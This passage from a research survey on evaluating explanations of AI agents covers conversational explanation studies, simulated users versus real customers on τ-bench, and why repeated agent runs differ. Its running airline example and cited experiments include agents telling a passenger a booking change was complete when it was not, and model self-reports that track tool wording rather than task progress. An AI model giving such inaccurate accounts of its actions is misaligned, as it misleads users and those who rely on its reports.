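possible dialogues about a single run. If 30 people chose among the follow-ups at random, they would form 435 pairs, and each pair would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking the same path. On average, fewer than one pair would have had the same conversation. Real users would match more often, because some questions are more obvious than others, but they can also phrase each question in many ways. Method B has a separate set of dialogues, since its users respond to different answers. Limiting everyone to two turns would reduce the count to 16, at the price of cutting off the users who need longer.

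Kim and colleagues consider the objection that a conversation leaves no shared artefact. People can all look at the same map of the pixels that mattered to an image classifier, criticise it and come to agree on it, but nobody else has had Ana's conversation. They reply that the model can write a summary report at the end, like the notes of a meeting, which people can check and improve over several rounds.

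The reply is right that a summary gives other people something to examine, but a summary does not make two conversations comparable. In the summaries, Ana's ticket would allow free changes and Ben's fare check would be pending. Reviewers could agree on the contents of both and still not know whether method A is better than method B. A summary can also leave out the sentence that misled the user, so researchers should keep the full dialogue with it.

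### The wording around a tool

Text other than users' questions can also change an explanation. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether models' reports about themselves stay stable when only the description of a tool changes. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new demand, so the task was impossible. Each model also had a second tool that did nothing for the task. This tool was described as a way to clear accumulated strain and reset the model to a neutral state in the treatment runs, and as a plain status check in the control runs.

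With every tool call, the model had to rate its own "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider compared the model's rating when it used the second tool with its rating at the next call.

| Model | Change after the relief tool | Change after the status check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

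Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the relief tool, although none of the 200 runs, including follow-up experiments, succeeded at the task. Each model had only ten runs per condition. The gap between the two tools was clear for Opus and Gemini, borderline for Grok, and possibly due to chance for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were low to begin with.

In a follow-up, the soothing description produced an average drop of 1.29 points even when the tool's response was neutral. Szeider also told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress on the task. Gemini and Grok still reported relief, Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

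Szeider leaves two interpretations open. The models may have produced text that suited the description without any change in their internal state. Or the description may have changed their internal state, which they then reported accurately, like a patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill. In either case, the ratings are a poor guide to progress on the task.

The experiment has limited relevance to explanations of tool use because the models rated a supposed state instead of explaining an action. The tool format also required the ratings, whereas Ana asks her question in conversation. One side result is closer to the airline case. Grok used the relief tool for 32.2% of its calls and the status check for 10.0%, and Opus and Gemini also used the relief tool more than twice as often as the status check. The wording of a tool may therefore change both what an agent does and what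 it later reports.

That complicates the obvious test of method A. A researcher could describe the Flex tool as "quick and hassle-free" in half of the runs, without changing what it does, and ask the agent each time why it used the tool. If the stated reason changed from the fare class to convenience, the explanation might still be faithful, because the new description could have become a cause of the choice. The researcher would first have to check whether the description changes how often the agent picks the tool. If it doesn't, a change in the stated reason is fairly good evidence that the explanation reflects the wording of the description rather than the cause of the choice.

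### Lay readers and experts

Explanation methods can also adapt to the reader. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), a language model explained why a system had recommended films. It avoided jargon when the prompt described a lay reader, and wrote about algorithms and knowledge graphs for a technical reader. When the prompt left out the user's preferences, the model invented some. An airline agent that tailors its explanation to a passenger it knows little about could also invent preferences.

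Readers cannot always tell which audience an explanation was tailored to. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) tested explanations of task plans, each written for non-experts, experts in the field or AI experts. In a construction case, participants identified the intended audience 49.8% of the time, which is above chance.

The same explanation can also affect readers differently. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations written by a language model to charts like those SHAP and LIME produce. On five-point scales, people then rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher. The gains were larger for people with less previous exposure to such charts, but they were gains in people's own ratings, not in tested understanding.

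*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) examined what lay people and experts base their trust on by having 22 computer science students and 22 doctors judge image classifiers. The doctors were the experts on chest X-rays. For one butterfly task, the researchers taught only the students what to look for, making them the experts. For another butterfly task, the researchers taught both groups.

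Each explanation highlighted part of the image and came with a score for how faithful the explanation was to the model. The highlighted part either made sense to someone who knew the subject or didn't, and the score was either very high or very low. Participants recommended or rejected the model. Experts went by whether the highlighted part fitted what they already knew, while lay people tended to go by the faithfulness score.

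The finding for experts is firmer, because some results for lay people were not statistically significant. The researchers also drew the highlights by hand for models that did not exist, and analysed only lay people who misclassified all four images and experts who classified all four correctly. Zhu and colleagues cite the study as a reason to tailor explanations of agentic systems to their users while allowing for the users' biases.

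For methods A and B, the expert result is more worrying than the lay result. An engineer who has often seen wrong notes lead to wrong tool calls would probably trust B's summary, even in the version of the example where the order of the tools was the real cause. Unlike the lay people in the experiment, passengers get no faithfulness score, so they would have to judge the explanation by how it sounds. Studies should report results for experts and lay people separately, because averaging them could hide opposite preferences.

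*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) suggests a useful middle group of people who know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer. For the airline, these might be new call-centre staff. The study also controlled how often the AI was right. If an AI is almost always right, readers who trust everything will do well with any explanation, so a comparison of A and B needs enough faulty runs.

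### Four study designs

Researchers can let users influence the agent's run, the choice of questions, both or neither.

| Design | The run | The questions about it |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted questions | Recorded, same for everyone | Chosen by the researcher |
| Free questions about one recorded run | Recorded, same for everyone | Each participant's own |
| Reading another person's dialogue | Recorded, same for everyone | An earlier participant's |
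| Free use from the start | Each participant's own | Each participant's own |

Scripted questions give the cleanest comparison. A study that uses them estimates how well A and B answer a particular list of questions about particular runs. *SimXAI* (2026) gave participants questions to work on with a conversational explanation system. Most questions were drawn at random from a pool, but some were always included, and certain questions had fixed follow-ups. A menu of questions controls the dialogue slightly less. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), a study with 97 participants, one group got a single explanation while the other chose from four questions and could stop at any time. If people can ask each of four questions at most once, there are only 65 possible dialogues, including the one in which they ask nothing.

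A script cannot show whether users would think of the right question. If it includes "Did you check whether there's a fee?", every participant learns what only Ben would have found out. The choice of questions can also affect the result, as in the experiment by Hong and Roth, so it is safer to collect the questions from real passengers beforehand. Fixed follow-ups also have to make sense after either method's answer, which rules out many questions people would naturally ask next.

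When participants can ask **free questions about one recorded run**, a study estimates the combined effect of the explanation method and the questions it leads people to ask. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) used this design, but its participants were given an explanation of a neural network instead of a run. Some discussed the explanation with a human expert who played the part of the system, and others reread it for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Before and after, everyone had to pick the most accurate of three models. Conversation improved understanding, acceptance and trust, but rereading did not. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) kept the before-and-after comparison but had an AI system answer the questions.

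It is less clear that conversation is better than a good list of answers. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compared the two, and its preliminary results left open whether conversation improves what people can do. When participants ask their own questions, researchers also cannot tell which answer made the difference, or whether a method that did well on one run would do well on another. Participants who look at Ana's run have no flight of their own at stake, so they may give up sooner than she would.

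Researchers can have participants **read another person's dialogue** to estimate what an onlooker gets from a finished conversation. In a related study, *HiBRIDGE* (2026), participants watched clips of a robot talking with two people. In one task, the clip stopped just before the robot spoke, and participants predicted whom it would address and what kind of thing it would say, first without an explanation and then with one. This design gives all participants the same material, which live conversations do not.

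This design alone cannot show how much people gain from asking their own questions, but it can help measure that gain when combined with the previous design. The researcher would give each new participant the dialogue of a randomly chosen earlier participant, then ask both the same test questions. If the people who asked questions do better than those who only read the dialogues, asking helped them beyond the text it produced. The benefit might come from closer attention or from questions that addressed the person's own confusion, and the comparison would not distinguish between the two.

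A study with **free use from the start** estimates the overall effect of giving people one explanation method or the other, including any effect on how they use the agent. The airline ultimately cares about this overall effect. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), 131 people used a planning system, 65 with explanations from templates and 66 with explanations through a language model. They had ten minutes to practise and fifteen minutes for the main task.

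This design cannot separate the effect of better explanations from the effect of better runs. A passenger who asks for an explanation halfway through may reword the request, which changes what the agent does next. Excluding participants can also bias the results. The planning study kept only people who finished, made at least two attempts and opened the explanations at least once. If one type of explanation had put more people off, that group would have lost more participants, and the groups would no longer have been comparable. Analysing everyone assigned to a method is safer.

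Comparing people who asked for explanations with people who didn't is an unreliable way to measure the effect of explanations, because people chose whether to ask. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an exploratory study of 27 people, only six asked the coding agent to explain the codebase. If such users understand the code better or worse than others, the reason may be their background or habits rather than the explanations.

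Free use is still worth studying, because people are poor at predicting which agent will suit them. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) asked 16 users of coding agents to predict how they would rank three agents, then showed them how each agent would have handled part of one of their own recorded sessions. Afterwards, 14 gave a different ranking, and 10 changed their first choice. Half noticed that the agents differed in how they worked with the user. The replays used a language model to simulate each participant's replies to the agents.

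## Using simulated users in place of people

Studies in which people use an agent freely are expensive because every new comparison needs new participants. Many evaluators therefore use a simulated user, a language model playing the customer. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* that companies can add features to an AI assistant weekly or even daily, while an ordinary user study takes weeks to plan, recruit for and analyse. A simulated user is available immediately, costs little, and can give every agent the same request.

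A study of explanations could use a simulated user to play the customer, rate the agent, or read an explanation and answer questions about it. Researchers have tested the first two uses fairly thoroughly on agents, but have tested the third only on explanations of simpler systems.

### Inside a customer-service test

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task comes with a database, the company's policies and a written instruction for the user. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is in stock, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The instruction also includes a short persona, which describes the customer as detail-oriented.

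The agent does not see this instruction, so it has to learn the customer's goal from the conversation. The simulating model reads the instruction and writes a message, the agent calls tools or replies, and the two take turns until the conversation ends. A program then passes the run only if the database is in the expected state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed.

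In the airline example, the hidden instruction might read: "You have a ticket for Tuesday and want to fly on Thursday. If there is a fee, keep the Tuesday flight." After the eight steps, the record shows a Thursday flight awaiting a fare check. The program would mark the run as failed, even though the agent told the passenger the change was complete.

### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered the full set. Then 31 language models played the same customers, with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers combined six comparisons into a User-Sim Index (USI) from 0 to 100:

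$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\right)$$

The four $D$ scores cover communication style, how much information users give and when, how they ask for or express clarity, and how they react when things go wrong. Each is an average over several measured habits. If a simulator shows a habit at rate $M$ and people show it at rate $H$, the score for that habit is

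$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages and people did in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the agent's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with human users. The gap is averaged over five levels of task difficulty, with more weight on levels that have more tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's ratings of the same conversations.

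DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. The scores for people come from comparing the human groups with one another, so they show roughly the best score that could be expected from a simulator.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
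| Task outcomes, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Whole index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within the GPT family. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. The study predates today's leading models, but its results give little reason to assume that a newer model will be more realistic.

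The simulators were generally too cooperative and too uniform. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's messages. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later could not say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. In the same task, GPT-4o wrote full sentences, said without being asked that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

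Simulators were also slow to object. When the agent found the wrong booking in another task, the human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised, asked for help, and told the agent to add bags to one of the bookings anyway. The examples are clearer evidence than the reaction score, which counts angry or accusing words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

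All this makes the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators, and most general-purpose simulators produced a higher rate than people did. The four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour produced lower rates. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, treats a similar drop, seen with user models trained on real conversations, as a sign that those models are more realistic. But Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop in their study to the models' trouble following complex instructions, and some of the conversations support this explanation, such as those in which one trained model opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

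As raters, the simulators scored the experience of using the agent higher than people did, but scored task completion slightly lower. GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's for the agent's human-likeness, on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, on a five-point scale. Its scores for task completion were somewhat lower. The database check did not match people's judgments either, since people considered 70.6% of the runs it marked as failed to be successful.

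Asking GPT-5-mini to behave more realistically did not solve the problem. The researchers told it to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Over 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human participants were playing a role, with no real booking at stake. The researchers also kept only conversations that a model rated as careful enough, which may have removed some of the most confused or impatient people. If so, the gap between simulators and real customers could be larger than the index shows.

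### Which people a simulator resembles

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated users stand in for some groups of people better than others. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

First, the researchers changed only the model that played the customer, using all 115 retail tasks. The same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reader could easily mistake this gap of nearly 9 points for a difference between two agents.

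On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated users and 45.2% with Americans. These averages are close, but the simulator was further off on some tasks, in both directions. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. They ran each task five times with the simulator and sorted the tasks by the number of successes. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks probably had a higher true success rate. This would not explain the differences between groups, because everyone drew from the same tasks.

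The table shows results for participants aged 18 to 34. Calibration error is in percentage points, and a lower figure means the simulator matched that group more closely.

| Group | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

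Differences in success between countries could be due to chance. The gap between the two American dialects was clearer. Across all ages, their success rates were 50.6% and 39.4%, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3. The gap was widest among people over 55, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group took part.

Changing the simulator's prompt made it more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for Indian and Kenyan participants but increased it for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and city improved the match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya worsened the match by 8.6 points.

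### Possible effects on a comparison of explanations

Neither study tested explanations, so we can only infer what their results mean for the agent's own account (method A) and the trace summary (method B). The most obvious risk is that a simulated passenger accepts a bad explanation too easily. If the agent's account falsely states that the ticket allows free changes, a simulated passenger more agreeable than Ben might thank the agent and leave without asking about a fee, and the researchers would record a satisfied user.

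Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people. But simulated users may not ask the questions that expose an error, and the study did not count those.

The hidden instruction could also affect the result. If it mentions that Saver tickets have a fee, the simulated passenger may contradict method A at once, unlike a real passenger who has forgotten the fare rules. If it leaves the fee out, the simulated passenger may have no reason to doubt the answer. The researcher should therefore find out what real passengers know before writing the instruction.

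Generous ratings don't distort a comparison if they raise both methods' scores equally, but the top of the scale limits how far the higher score can rise. People might give method A 2.5 out of 5 and method B 3.5, while a lenient simulator gives them 4.6 and 4.8. Method B still scores higher, but the difference has shrunk from 1 point to 0.2 and would be easy to miss. Simulators aren't always lenient, though. The simulated shoppers in the study by Sun and colleagues were less satisfied than the people they imitated.

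If simulated users also produce the runs, there may be fewer mistakes to explain. At the success rates above, 100 conversations with people would contain about 36 failures, and 100 with the simulator that gave the highest success rate would contain about 22. The failures may also have different causes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. A method that explains agent errors well but users' misunderstandings badly would therefore look better with simulated users than with people.

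### Simulated readers of explanations

A few researchers have tested directly whether language models can replace people who read explanations. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used language models to repeat a study in which people read explanations of an app's decisions about drink-driving limits or chemical safety. Some explanations gave the causes of a decision, and others described what would have changed it. Readers rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted further decisions, and stated their confidence. The two best of seven models reproduced six of the original study's nine statistical conclusions.

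The models did best on predictions and worst on confidence. Simulated readers might therefore miss an effect like the main one in Hong and Roth's experiment, where explanations raised volunteers' confidence much more than their accuracy.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran a broader test, using 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies. The tasks were improving a classifier, learning a rule, deciding when to rely on an AI, choosing how to respond to a rejected loan, and deciding whether to see a recommended film. The researchers compared rankings instead of raw scores, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average correlation was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

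Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and half of all possible orders of three items correlate positively with the correct one. A positive result from one model in one of these studies is therefore weak evidence. The positive averages of all 14 models are stronger evidence, although models with similar training may make similar mistakes.

Kenny and colleagues also explain when a ranking should survive. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be people's average scores with each method, and let $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ be the simulator's errors in estimating them. The order is safe if

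$$|\epsilon_A - \epsilon_B| < |\mu_A - \mu_B|$$

Suppose people predict the agent correctly 63% of the time with method A and 60% with method B. A simulator that overestimates both by 15 points still ranks A first. One that overestimates A by 12 points and B by 17 gets 75% and 77%, and ranks B first. Large errors don't change the ranking if they are the same for both methods, but when the methods differ by only a few points, slightly unequal errors can reverse it.

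Rankings were most reliable when the explanations differed greatly in kind and had clearly different effects on people. Methods A and B both produce a short text about the same run, so their ranking may be unreliable. Simulated readers can also be too good at the task. In one text-classification test, the models did so well without help that explanations could do little to improve their answers.

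None of the human studies behind these tests involved explanations of an agent's run, but researchers already use simulated readers to compare explanation methods. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict a model's answers from different kinds of explanation, then ranked the explanations by how much they helped.

### The case for simulators

Defenders of simulated users generally present them as an addition to human studies. *ConSim* (2025) says that they do not replace real people but allow much larger experiments, and that the approximate results can justify a later human study. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues make a similar argument about specialists. A hospital could use simulated readers instead of laypeople for early feedback, and improve an explanation before asking busy doctors to evaluate it.

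They also argue that many decisions need only a ranking. *GAUGE* (2026) tested 25 customer-service agents with simulated users and a model judge. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.94 with one based on an objective check of the results. However, satisfaction ratings were unrelated to task success, so even when a test ranks agents well, some of its ratings may still be unreliable.

Simulators can also match a group's overall behavior without matching what each person does. Sun and colleagues had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then built a simulated copy of each person from a detailed survey. The copies matched people's decisions to buy or not with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of them chose the same product as the person they were based on. A simulated copy of Ana might help estimate how many passengers will accept an explanation, but it would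 not reliably predict what Ana herself would ask.

Zhou and colleagues recommend simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons, but they object to treating success with a simulator as evidence of success with people.

### Checking a simulator

Researchers can use simulated users most safely when developing a study. Errors in the simulation do little harm at this stage because people will still supply the answers. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that creates 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds and lets researchers read their reasoning to see whether they all understood a question as intended. In the airline study, this might reveal that some readers take "Was the change free?" as a question about the price of the new flight. The researcher can then fix the question before any passenger sees it.

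Before using a simulator to compare methods, the researcher should test it with deliberate faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the checks used to evaluate simulators by giving simulated users ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of checks each caught only five or six of the ten, and all three missed the favouritism. Their combined scores were even higher for users who approved broken work. The researchers' new set caught all ten, though it helped that they had also chosen the faults.

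For explanations, the equivalent would be to give the simulated reader some explanations with a false cause or a missing step. If its ratings and predictions do not get worse where people's do, it is not suitable for comparing methods A and B. The researcher can also tell the simulated reader to favour method A and see whether the planned checks detect the bias.

The next step is to run the comparison with several simulating models, preferably from different companies, and report each result separately. These should preferably not include the model behind the agent or the trace summary, since language models may rate their own text more highly. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers also depend on the persona, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the answer format. Half of the simulated readers should therefore see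 method B first. Some should get no explanation, as a baseline.

If the study relies on ratings, a model trained to simulate users may be worth including. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators matched people's ratings of 909 conversations better than models that were only prompted to play users.

More simulated readers make a ranking more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. Kenny and colleagues found that samples of 100 recovered about 93% of the comparisons in a model's full results, and samples of 300 about 97%. These percentages measure how consistent a model's results are with each other. If all the models give higher ratings to fluent but false explanations, a larger sample will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

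The last step is to have people repeat part of the comparison. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers every domain. For the airline, this check should also include passengers who speak different varieties of English. The people who take part should not be the ones whose conversations the researcher used to improve the simulator.

With only two methods, a simulator that chose at random would agree with people half the time about which is better. The researcher should therefore also compare how large a difference people and simulators show between A and B, separately for successful runs, agent errors and user misunderstandings. If people and simulators disagree about which method is better, the researcher should go by the human result but still report the simulated one. If they agree, the researcher can use simulators to test further variations of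 A and B on similar runs, but should check with people again for any new kind of task or passenger.

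## Why repeated runs differ and what can be held fixed

The agent's runs can differ even if every passenger, real or simulated, sends it exactly the same words. To get comparable runs, a researcher has to know what causes these differences and which of them can be removed.

### Four sources of variation

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called a decoder picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a support agent with four possible next moves. At a temperature of 1, the agent has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, a 20.2% chance of passing the case to a human, a 14.2% chance of asking a question and a 1.9% chance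 of refusing. The chance of a lookup is 86.9% at a temperature of 0.5 and 45.3% at 2.

The random numbers come from a deterministic program, so the same starting number, or seed, produces the same choices if the model, the context and the arithmetic are also the same. At a temperature of 0, the decoder always picks the most probable token and needs no random numbers.

In practice the arithmetic often differs between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen3 model, asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

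Repeated runs can differ because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The airline's agent may therefore act differently because other people are using the same server.

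Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware configuration, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four small models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In the worst case, a model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

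Another remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, although a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. That version also accepts a seed for each request, which makes runs above temperature 0 repeatable. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the original software gives different results on different types of processor. All these remedies require control of the server, which users of closed models don't have. Users of some frontier models can't even set the temperature.

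The agent's tools can also return different results. Between two runs, another customer may take the last Thursday seat, or a slow booking system may cause the search to time out.

Finally, the provider may change the model without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 online model services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability. Two providers would not share details when the researchers asked about suspected changes. After such a change, customers may no longer be using the model that was evaluated, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out.

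| Source | Example in the airline run | What can hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The agent writes "Flex" instead of "Saver" | A seed, if the provider offers one and nothing else changes |
| Numerical effects | Two nearly tied tokens swap places when the server is busy | The researcher's own server with suitable software |
| Tool results | The last seat on Thursday has gone | Stored results, or a test copy of the booking system |
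| Model updates | The provider changes the model between two sessions | A saved copy of an open model |

With a closed model, a researcher can at least alternate between collecting the agent's own account and collecting the trace summary over the same days. If all the accounts came from March and all the summaries from May, a model update in April could look like a difference between the two methods.

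### From one token to a different run

At step 3 of the airline run, the agent has just read a record that says "Saver" and is writing its note. Suppose the model gives "Saver" a probability of 96% and "Flex" 3%, and the decoder draws "Flex". The model then computes every later token from a context that contains "Flex". At step 5, the model reads the note and gives the Flex tool's name a higher probability than the Saver tool's. The surrounding program turns the generated text into a tool call, and the booking system accepts it. The system's response also enters the context, and the agent then confirms a change that is not complete.

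If the decoder had drawn "Saver", the agent would probably have called the other tool and received a message about a fee. It might then have asked the passenger whether to go ahead. In an ordinary chat, a different token often changes only the phrasing, but an agent acts on its own text and then reads the result, so one token can change everything that follows.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports two runs in which Qwen3-32B tried to add a method to Django, a widely used web framework. At temperature 0, the runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In one run, the first tool call searched a single file, and in the other it searched a whole directory. The run that searched a single file found the right file but inserted the code in the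 wrong place, which broke the syntax. The run that searched the directory produced a correct fix.

Two runs cannot show that the different wording at token 94 decided the outcome. Thousands of later tokens could also have differed by chance, and the run that failed might have succeeded from the same point on another try. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) includes a similar pair, in which an agent fixed a bug after reading a test file but failed after reading the documentation instead. The paper warns that one pair of continuations does not establish what an action contributed.

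### How much agents vary

The Django case comes from a collection of 60,000 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) on 500 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model with two different programs for running the agent loop and at two temperatures, one of them 0. They ran each of these 12 combinations ten times on every task.

The share of tasks solved varied between sets of 500 runs. The gap between the best and worst of the ten sets was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be luck. DeepSWE-preview with one of the programs solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

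Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation, and in some combinations increased it. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average with the other program from 31.4% to 20.4%. A researcher who chooses temperature 0 to gain control may therefore explain a worse agent than the one people use.

Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first different token was 5 at the usual temperature and 56 at temperature 0. These figures count any difference in the text, including harmless ones, so they don't measure how soon the runs start to do different things.

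The three models are far behind today's best, but newer models also vary between runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports five attempts by each model at a set of engineering tasks, scored with partial credit. The average standard deviation within a task was 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable's score on the whole benchmark was the most stable, because good and bad attempts at different tasks cancelled out. *PLE* (2026) found the same pattern with Opus 5.5 on engineering problems. Average scores barely changed over three runs, but scores for a single task with a single agent program differed by 15.4 points on average.

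A stable average is reassuring for someone who is choosing a model, but an explanation usually concerns one task, where the variation is largest.

Recent models may be more consistent across runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents decided whether a data set contained evidence that financial returns were predictable. For three recent models, three runs on the same data all agreed in 70% to 85% of cases. For Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the Django study, all three agreed in 45% of cases when the data contained no real effect and in 15% when the data did contain one.

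Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, looked for the step at which runs begin to differ. They studied an agent that answers questions about software by searching its documentation, and ran it ten times on each of 739 questions. The agent found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten for only 50.9%. So for nearly a fifth of the questions, a single run could have shown either success or failure.

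They then used a model to compare the ten answers to each question in pairs. It judged the two answers to be different in 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs, or about a quarter. The researchers traced each of these pairs back to the first step where the agent had acted differently in the two runs.

| Where the two runs first differed | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Searching | 43.9% |
| Writing the final answer | 18.0% |
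| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

Differences in the number of first-round searches alone accounted for 20.1% of the pairs. For instance, when asked about reporting features, the agent ran four searches in one run and three in another. Even when the searches matched, the final answers could differ seriously. In one run the agent wrote that users cannot reset a certain kind of test environment, and in another it wrote that they can.

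The shares depend on how different two searches or pieces of reasoning must be to count as different, and Gupta and colleagues did not test other thresholds. The first difference between two runs may also not be why their answers differ. For example, an extra search may have returned nothing useful, and the answers may differ only because of a choice the agent made while writing. Even so, the table suggests that an explanation of the final answer alone would often start after the runs had already diverged.

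### Variation in the explanation of one run

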